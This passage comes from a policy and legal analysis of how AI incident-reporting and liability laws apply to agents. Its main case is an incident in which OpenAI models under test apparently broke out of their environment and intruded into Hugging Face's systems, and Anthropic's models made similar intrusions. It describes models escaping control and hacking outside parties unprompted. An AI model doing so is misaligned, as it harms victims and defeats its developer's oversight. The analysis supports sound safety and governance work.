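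- 24 July: OpenAI says it is reviewing the incident with external advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and promises to publish a technical report when the review is complete (Fortune (2026)).
- 25 July: Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly asks OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).
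- August: OpenAI staff give further details at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

The victim noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI said whose models had done it. METR's role as outside investigator was a safeguard, but OpenAI chose its own reviewers, and no regulator had set a date for their findings. Within days, other AI executives were demanding more details.

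Anthropic apparently found the three intrusions by its Claude models only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Every deadline in the table starts when a developer knows of or suspects an incident, so none would have made Anthropic look sooner.

### Why California's law did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reporting duty covers any of a developer's frontier models, released or not, and the state's form must ask about internal use, so the intrusion cannot have fallen below the threshold simply because OpenAI was still testing the models. Assuming that at least one of the two models took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether the intrusion had to be reported depends on whether it fits any of the four elements.

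The element about weights clearly does not fit. The models entered Hugging Face's systems, but nobody is known to have stolen or altered OpenAI's weights, and the intrusion caused no known injury. Under this element, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. The European code gives a developer five days to report the same theft.

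SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. But this wider definition is used to determine which employees the law protects, and does not add to what companies must report.

The element about catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the intrusion, which resembles two of the listed kinds of conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control. But a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss most naturally "materialises" when that disaster occurs, and no such disaster occurred. OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion if any harm from the listed conduct counted as harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, though that reading is strained.

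OpenAI lost control of its models, at least for a time, but the incident doesn't meet the loss-of-control element because that requires death or bodily injury. This is probably the clearest gap in the law, since an agent that has access to another company's computers for a weekend may well injure nobody.

The deception element does not require any injury, so it is the most arguable of the four. It has three conditions:

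- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Breaking out of a test environment subverts a control, but it need not involve deceiving anyone, just as a burglar who forces a window has not lied to the owner.
- The behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, but presumably not their willingness to defeat its own controls, so the exception for evaluations may not have applied.
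- The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. One could reasonably argue that it did, since models that can break into one company unsupervised might be able to break into a hospital. OpenAI could reply that the incident showed a badly secured test and said little about the risk of a disaster.

The state's conclusion is easiest to defend by citing the word "deceptive". But the developer makes this judgement first, in private, and a company that reads the law narrowly avoids having to report. California could consider the question in July because the two companies had already publicly disclosed what happened.

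Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* makes a related criticism, that a developer that discovers a new risk after releasing a model has no duty to report the specifics, or to act on them, until harm has occurred. Until then, it argues, only a loosely defined group of employees is left to warn anyone. This is right about most of the law but a little too strong, because the deception element does not require harm and large developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use.

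The New York and Illinois acts would not have changed the outcome. They use the same four elements, so their 72-hour deadline would not have begun.

### Whether European law applied

None of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident clearly fits the July case. There was no known death or injury. Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but it probably does not count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was probably not irreversible. If the models read personal data, they might have caused a breach of data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. It is also debatable whether the theft of information counts as serious harm to property.

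The Code of Practice fits much better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. An unauthorised intrusion involving what Hugging Face called "tens of thousands of automated actions" is surely a serious breach in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 16 July, the deadline would have been 21 July, the day of its announcement, but a public announcement does not replace a report to the AI Office. OpenAI could also argue that the code cannot broaden the act's requirements, and that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the harms in the act's definition.

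The larger dispute is about research. The act leaves pre-market research models out of its definition of a general-purpose model, and it also has a general exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest whether the act covers these incidents at all, because both companies were testing models when the intrusions happened.

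The argument is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale on 9 July. If Sherman's dating is right, the intrusion came after that, so the model was no longer at the stage "before" release. OpenAI might reply that the version under test, perhaps without its safeguards, was a different product from the one on sale, but that reply would be weak. A provider of a model on the market has a continuing duty to manage its risks, and removing the safeguards does not create a new model in any useful sense.

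The research argument is stronger for the second model, if it was still unreleased. The Commission could answer that the act also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if it did not apply before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exclusion seems to apply to deliberate field trials, and OpenAI did not intend to test its models on a real company.

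The exemption's purpose supports the Commission's position more than its wording does. Lawmakers can exempt laboratories as long as experiments stay inside them, but this experiment did not. A court would still have to apply the text and might well find that the act does not cover an unreleased model.

### The Commission's inquiries

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the European inquiries on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

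The word "voluntarily" suggests that the companies did not regard the documents as mandatory reports, although both have signed the code. If so, the first serious test of European incident reporting depended mainly on newspapers, company blogs and cooperation, and little on the formal duty to report.

Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. It wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the duties had applied for a year by then.

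A formal investigation would be worthwhile even without a fine, because the Commission would have to state whether a cyber intrusion by a model under test is reportable. Developers could then plan accordingly. The main danger is that the Commission rules narrowly on GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves the rules for unreleased models as unclear as before.

### Proposals to change California's law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during development, including during training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

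The request drew suspicion, partly because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Fortune that big companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Supporting regulation could also help the company repair its reputation after the intrusion.

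These motives are plausible, but they do not justify rejecting the proposal. California could limit the harm to competitors by applying the monitoring duty only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as it already does for the law's heavier duties. The drawback is that a small company that trains a model capable of breaking into other firms would be exempt. The state could partly address this by requiring basic isolation and logging from every frontier developer.

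A more serious weakness is that monitoring would not by itself produce reports. With better monitoring, OpenAI would have seen the July intrusion sooner, but it would still have had no duty to report it unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The simplest amendment would add any case in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control, even if nobody is hurt. A second could count the theft of model weights without requiring an injury. A developer can usually establish either event from its logs, without judging whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

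According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through certain events, including a model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested.

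The July intrusion would probably have met this definition, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased. Wiener is therefore right about reporting. But SB 1047 also contained much heavier duties to prevent harm, and one unreported intrusion is not enough to justify them. California could adopt the old bill's approach to incidents without the rest of the bill.

### What near-miss reporting could borrow from aviation

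Even a wider definition of incidents would miss cases where an agent gets past one barrier but the next one stops it. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort that information as one of the first choices in carrying out SB 53. Both problems are familiar in aviation, where two systems work side by side.

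American aviation has both compulsory and voluntary incident reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including some that hurt nobody, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can voluntarily report lesser problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

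By this standard, the Hugging Face intrusion belongs in the compulsory system. A model that leaves its test environment and enters someone else's network is comparable to an aircraft whose controls fail, which investigators would examine even if nobody died. The confidential system would suit smaller events, such as an agent that reached the open internet and did nothing there.

The analogy works less well for confidentiality. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from so many people that it can hide the source of any one of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If one year's report includes a single escape from a cyber test, most people in the industry will guess whose it was. The first report may also omit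 the Hugging Face intrusion, since the state decided that the law did not cover it.

The volume of reports is a more manageable problem. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 agent tests a month, and in one of every 5,000 the agent tries to reach something outside the test. If every attempt were reportable, the developer would send 100 reports a month, and officials might overlook the one that mattered. If the isolation stops 99 of those attempts, a rule covering only attempts that get past at least one barrier would produce one report. Developers should still count the blocked attempts, because a rise in that number could be an early warning.

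Liability gives companies a strong reason not to report incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not prevent anyone from using them in court, and by October Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI incidents included a lawsuit over Hugging Face. A waiver like the FAA's would encourage reports of small failures. It should not cover intrusions that harmed somebody, because victims should not lose a claim when the developer files a report. Reports by individual engineers and evaluators would also help, as in aviation, where pilots can report without their airline's permission.

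Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of an escape could teach other people how to arrange one. But the summer's events are good evidence for sharing at least the outline. OpenAI's announcement didn't explain how to reproduce the escape, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find three more victims.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories could also leave out near misses, because the agreement applies to serious incidents. It would be more useful if they agreed on a short list of events that trigger an alert and how many days they have to send it.

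A confidential system would also need a recipient that developers trust. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate because it has the technical staff and no power to impose fines. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June after learning of a flaw in Fable's safeguards. Developers will therefore hesitate to report near misses to CAISI unless Congress forbids it to pass on names except when lives are in danger.

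## What the rules require of companies that build agents

Most duties on dual-use models, including incident reporting, fall mainly on the companies that train them. Many companies that sell agents don't train models but connect another company's model to tools, and the customer decides which passwords and files the agent gets. How much harm the agent can do depends on all of these choices.

The EU AI Act distinguishes between model providers, which develop the model, system providers, which build the product around it, and deployers, which use the product under their own authority. One company can hold several roles, as a model developer does when it sells its own agent. SB 53 places duties only on model developers.

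### Three firms and their customers

Firm A earns $3 billion a year and has trained a frontier model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Firm B has forty employees and uses A's API to build a security agent. The agent reads a customer's code, probes the customer's servers and proposes fixes. B's first customer is a hospital.

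Firm C downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, whose training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It fine-tunes the model on 2 billion tokens of recorded office work and sells it as an agent that operates a computer as an employee would, with a browser, files and email. A recruitment agency buys the agent. All these organisations do business in California and the EU.

| | US federal policy | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
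|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | May volunteer the model for testing | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights, document the model for builders |
| Firm B | No duty under Executive Order 14409 | None | Duties for AI systems, much heavier if the agent is high-risk |
| Firm C | No duty under Executive Order 14409 | None | As for B; model duties only after a very large modification |
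| Hospital and agency | No duty under Executive Order 14409 | None | Few duties unless the agent is high-risk |

The federal testing scheme applies to model developers and reportedly excludes open models such as the one C uses. But federal action against A can hurt B. When the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that had built products on Fable lost access too. B would have no say in such a dispute, so it should know in advance how to run its agent on another model.

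SB 53 does not apply to B, which trains no models, or to C, whose fine-tuning uses too little compute. By the usual formula, C's fine-tuning took 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 operations, about 1/20,000 of the law's threshold.

Europe comes closer to covering all three. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents, which are not a separate legal category. B and C must therefore respect the act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since August 2026, they have also had transparency duties if their agents interact with people or generate content.

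C would take on a model provider's duties only if its fine-tuning took more than a third of the original training computation, and it used one 2,500th of that. It would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. Even then, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it would have to document only its own changes and new training data.

C should not rely entirely on this arithmetic. According to the law firm Freshfields, the question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission presumes such a change when the modification exceeds the computing threshold. Training that removes a model's refusals could well increase that risk even if it uses little computing. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of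 Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

B and C also have a right to information. A must give builders documentation on the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. Publishers of free and open-source models are normally exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk, so the company that published C's model must provide the same documentation. The act does not specify how detailed the documentation must be. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer could report good general performance with a few vague caveats, and that builders have few ways to demand more.

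### When an agent is high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws. It can also qualify because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assisting a court. The rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on both categories.

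B's agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 of the act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This would change if B added a feature that scored the hospital's staff as possible insider threats, because Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

C's agent is more likely to be high-risk because it can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, C could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms while advertising how quickly the agent reads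 CVs. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies to draft promotional material with this in mind.

Suppose C does consistently limit its agent to booking travel and filling in forms, and the agency uses it to rank applicants anyway. The agency has then changed the agent's purpose, so it takes on the provider's duties. C must help the agency by supplying documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless C has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

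The agency still has these duties if a recruiter approves each ranking, because human involvement has no effect on the classification under the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The duties also apply if the agency uses one agent to collect applicants' records and another to rank them, since WSGR Data Advisor reports that the draft treats such a combination as a single system.

So the builder of an agent that can break into a hospital's network may have lighter duties than the builder of one that sorts CVs. This makes sense for a law that aims to protect applicants from unfair decisions, but it is a poor fit for dual-use risks. The act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that foreseeable misuse is not, in itself, part of that purpose. The act requires a provider to assess foreseeable misuse only if its system is high-risk, however useful the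 system would be to a criminal.

The classification is also hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Agents are unlikely to be easier to classify, because a customer can give an agent a new task with a single sentence.

### What changes after the model is finished

The first version of B's agent only reads the hospital's code and suggests fixes. A year later, B gives it a command line, a library of exploits and a store of passwords so it can demonstrate flaws on the live network. The model is the same, but the agent can now shut down the computers on a ward.

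California does not require a new transparency report from A, because A's model has not changed, and it requires nothing from B in either year. The agent's purpose is still cybersecurity, so it probably remains outside the EU's high-risk category. The change that matters most to the hospital's safety may therefore create no new duty for anyone.

The European rules address part of the problem. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it is classified as having systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also calls for developers to test models with tools and scaffolds. A developer therefore has to test its model as some kind of agent, but it may never see the agent another company builds with that model. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular setting.

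The rules cover the company that wrote the exploit library even less. Gardhouse and colleagues note that makers of agents' tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the act, which relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. The hospital, which decides whether the agent gets an administrator's password, also has few duties. The builder of a high-risk agent must design it for human oversight and specify the measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that even then the deployer has no clear duty to put those measures in place.

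Enforcement is also divided. The EU AI Office supervises A's model, while a national market surveillance authority normally supervises B's agent. If A sold an agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both. Because A and B are separate companies, two regulators would have to cooperate to investigate an accident at the hospital.

### Whether to regulate the agent itself

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules for models and systems are enough. They want regulators to look at how agents behave in use, pool the information they already receive, and draw on areas of law such as contract, tort and financial regulation. They don't propose a licence for every agent.

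The case for rules at this level is good. B and the hospital can see things that A cannot, such as which servers the agent reaches and whether a request is normal there. Filters on a model work best when a single request is plainly harmful, and less well when only the whole sequence of actions is an attack. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* also calls for oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools.

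There are also good arguments for continuing to regulate the model, several of them from Gardhouse and colleagues. The model's developer decides when to release a new ability and who can use it, and one improvement to the model protects every agent built on it. It would be wasteful for a thousand builders each to train the same model not to produce prohibited content. The developer also has far more technical expertise than the agent's builder. If the law made the builder responsible for behaviour that only the developer can examine, the builder could do little except buy insurance or stop selling the agent.

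Human oversight of the agent also has limits. It takes time and depends on someone recognising an emergency early enough, and an emergency stop cannot undo an irreversible action.

Regulators also have too few staff to realistically review each new agent and each new tool. The AI Office had about 125 people in late 2025, spread over everything from robotics to legal compliance, while the evaluator METR had about 30 working on little more than the agentic risks of frontier models.

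These objections are convincing against a licensing system for agents, but much less so against a few basic duties. A lawmaker could leave tests of dangerous abilities with A and require whoever sets an agent's permissions to limit those permissions, keep logs and retest after major changes. To spare harmless products, the duties could apply only to agents that can change other people's systems or take consequential actions without approval. They would then cover B's second version but not its first. They would also cover a capable agent from a small company, which both the computing thresholds and the revenue thresholds in American state laws miss.

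### Standards and national guidance

For now, most rules written specifically for agents are voluntary. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents and services work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Because the initiative is meant to speed up adoption and strengthen American leadership as well as make agents secure, it is unlikely to produce a list of prohibitions.

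The work on identity may be the most useful part for B. If its agent logs in with the hospital administrator's account, no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the administrator deleted a file. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about agents' identity and authorization, and CAISI planned meetings, starting in April, about what prevents particular industries from adopting agents.

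CAISI also asked the public about agent security in January. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, describes the answers. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They saw a role for government in practical guidance, information-sharing and standards. The report records respondents' opinions, which are not evidence that any particular safeguard works.

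Singapore has given more practical advice. It released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework written specifically for agents. The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and instead describes common features, such as planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. It asks organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. C and the recruitment agency could both follow this advice, but neither is legally required to.

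China's Interim Measures on generative AI have been binding since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, and exempt systems that are not offered to the public. They could cover C's agent if C sold it to Chinese consumers. But they were written for generated content, and are a weak basis for controlling what an agent may do with someone's passwords.

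The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more recent report with many Chinese contributors, focuses on permissions. It recommends dividing responsibility according to each organisation's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. It examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting risks, permissions and deployment. The report relies on public information and warns against treating the sample as a ranking, but its finding fits the American and European rules, which cover models far more than permissions.

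### Criminal liability

Criminal law applies to all three firms and their customers, whatever their size. Executive Order 14409 gives priority to prosecuting crimes committed with AI, and it names the federal offences of identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Its clause on data theft by agents, as printed in the Federal Register, concerns data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

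The order creates no new crime and applies most clearly to deliberate misuse. If the recruitment agency tells C's agent to break into a rival's database and copy its client list, the agency's staff are the obvious defendants. C's liability would depend largely on whether it knew about the plan and helped.

An agent that breaks in without instructions is much harder to deal with, because it is difficult to find a person who intended the break-in. Suppose the hospital asks B's agent to check its booking system. The agent finds a password for a server at an outside laboratory, logs in, and copies patient records to confirm that the password works. The access is unauthorised because the hospital can authorise tests of its own network but not of the laboratory's.

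The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department requires its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. B's staff were asleep when the agent found the password, and nobody at the hospital had heard of the laboratory's server. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not turn to the current law to bring charges over incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion.

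Others think the law reaches further. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". His comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it adds an element the actual case lacks, a person who decided to break in. The comparison fits Anthropic's incidents even less well because, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts, some of Anthropic's prompts told the models that their surroundings were a simulation. A human tester whose employer had said this would also have had a good defence.

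Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known that it was possible. Later companies would indeed know of the risk, but liability under the statute depends on intent, and a company that knows its agents sometimes escape may not intend them to enter a particular computer.

One part of the CFAA covers reckless damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company could be liable under this provision if it switched off a model's safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks. OpenAI says its test environment had one such connection, through another company's software, and that the models found a flaw in it. The lawyers call their theory plausible, but no court has ruled on it. Its weakness is that the access must be intentional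 even if the damage is only reckless, because the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then "recklessly causes damage".

The 1991 case they cite, *United States v. Morris*, has the same limitation as a precedent. Robert Morris was convicted after his self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But he wrote the program to spread to other people's computers, even if he did not mean to do so much damage, whereas B wrote its agent to test the hospital. The precedent would be much stronger against a company that released an agent to look for weaknesses across the whole internet.

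Courts have also begun to decide who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Perplexity's browser assistant shopped on Amazon for users after Amazon told Perplexity it did not authorise this. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers California, lifted an injunction against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon, because the user's browser always communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers only analysed screenshots and sent back instructions.

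The ruling is narrow, and the judges expressly declined to set general legal rules for agents, but it suggests that a product's design affects who could be liable. B's agent runs on B's servers and connects directly to the hospital, so B could more easily be considered the one accessing a computer. C's agent runs on the customer's machine, which suggests that the customer is the one accessing it. If C's agent then broke into a website without being told to, the customer might have accessed the website without intending to, while C might have neither accessed it nor intended to. The agent cannot be the defendant because the court held that it is not a person, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

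Congress could close this gap. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Whom the bill would cover depends on whether "operator" means the builder, the customer or both. Bailey doubts that this change would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A narrower offence of recklessly running any autonomous program without adequate containment would keep that neutrality, and it would describe what went wrong better than a charge of intentional hacking.

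### Civil liability

According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a plaintiff suing for negligence would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. If the laboratory sues for negligence, it doesn't need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. B would have to explain why its agent could use a password for a server outside the hospital's network. The hospital might share the blame if it had approved an unlimited search, and A might too if it had known of the behaviour and not warned B.

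Each incident makes foreseeability easier to prove. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that Google's Gemini had hacked other companies. After these incidents, a builder could hardly claim that nobody expected an agent to leave its assigned target.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked, though he added that he might not go quite so far about AI models (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). American courts generally hold the owner of a wild animal liable even if the cage was locked. If they treated agents the same way, B could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. For now, courts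 seem more likely to apply negligence, which would allow that defense.

The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses, but only if the act was violated, so a civil claim faces the same problem of intent as a prosecution. Contract claims avoid this problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of a platform's terms perhaps the most immediate claim against an agent's operator. It cites a UK AISI test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. No agent escaped, but GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms. Ropes & Gray likewise notes that websites can still enforce their terms against agents after the Perplexity ruling.

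Some of the experts Johnson interviewed think the Federal Trade Commission could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, although they can rely on other EU law. Victims may also decide a lawsuit is not worth it. *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to loosen an agent's safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people who approved it. This record can serve as evidence that the company acted carefully, or that it knew about a danger and went ahead, so it protects only companies that act on what their assessments find.

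### A working list

B and C can prepare for both accidents and lawsuits by taking a few routine measures, most of which no AI law yet requires. The limits on the agent's permissions should be technical where possible. A firewall that blocks every address outside the hospital's network would have kept the agent away from the laboratory's server, but an instruction in the prompt might not have.

Companies need a clear rule for when to retest an agent. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* recommends reviewing an agent's legal classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or users change. B could rerun its security tests at those times, and whenever A replaces the model behind the API.

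The firms and their customers also need each other's help after an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the information needed to find its cause may be spread across several companies. A has records of the model's outputs, B has the tool calls, and the hospital knows which accounts the agent used. A's reporting deadlines may not begin until B or the hospital tells it what happened.

In the table, "high-risk" refers to the EU category, whose main duties begin in December 2027.

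| Measure | Law | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Data protection law already limits access to personal data; providers of high-risk agents must manage foreseeable risks | Grant only the tools and passwords the task needs, and block systems outside the agreed scope |
| Logs | Deployers of high-risk agents must keep logs | Record every tool call, approval and change of permissions for other agents too |
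| Identity | EU transparency rules apply if the agent interacts with people | Give each agent its own account, never an employee's login |
| Human oversight | Providers must design high-risk agents for it; deployers must assign competent people | Require approval before irreversible actions, and practise stopping the agent |
| Retesting after tool changes | Providers of high-risk agents must keep their risk management up to date; SB 53 requires nothing of B or C | Retest after any change to the tools, permissions, model or purpose |
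| Incident contacts | A must report certain incidents to California and the EU; providers of high-risk agents must report serious ones | Name a contact at the developer, the builder and the customer, and agree who preserves which records |
| Record of safety decisions | A must document its risk assessments under SB 53 and EU law; providers of high-risk agents need technical documentation | Write down who loosened a safeguard, why, and what contained the risk |
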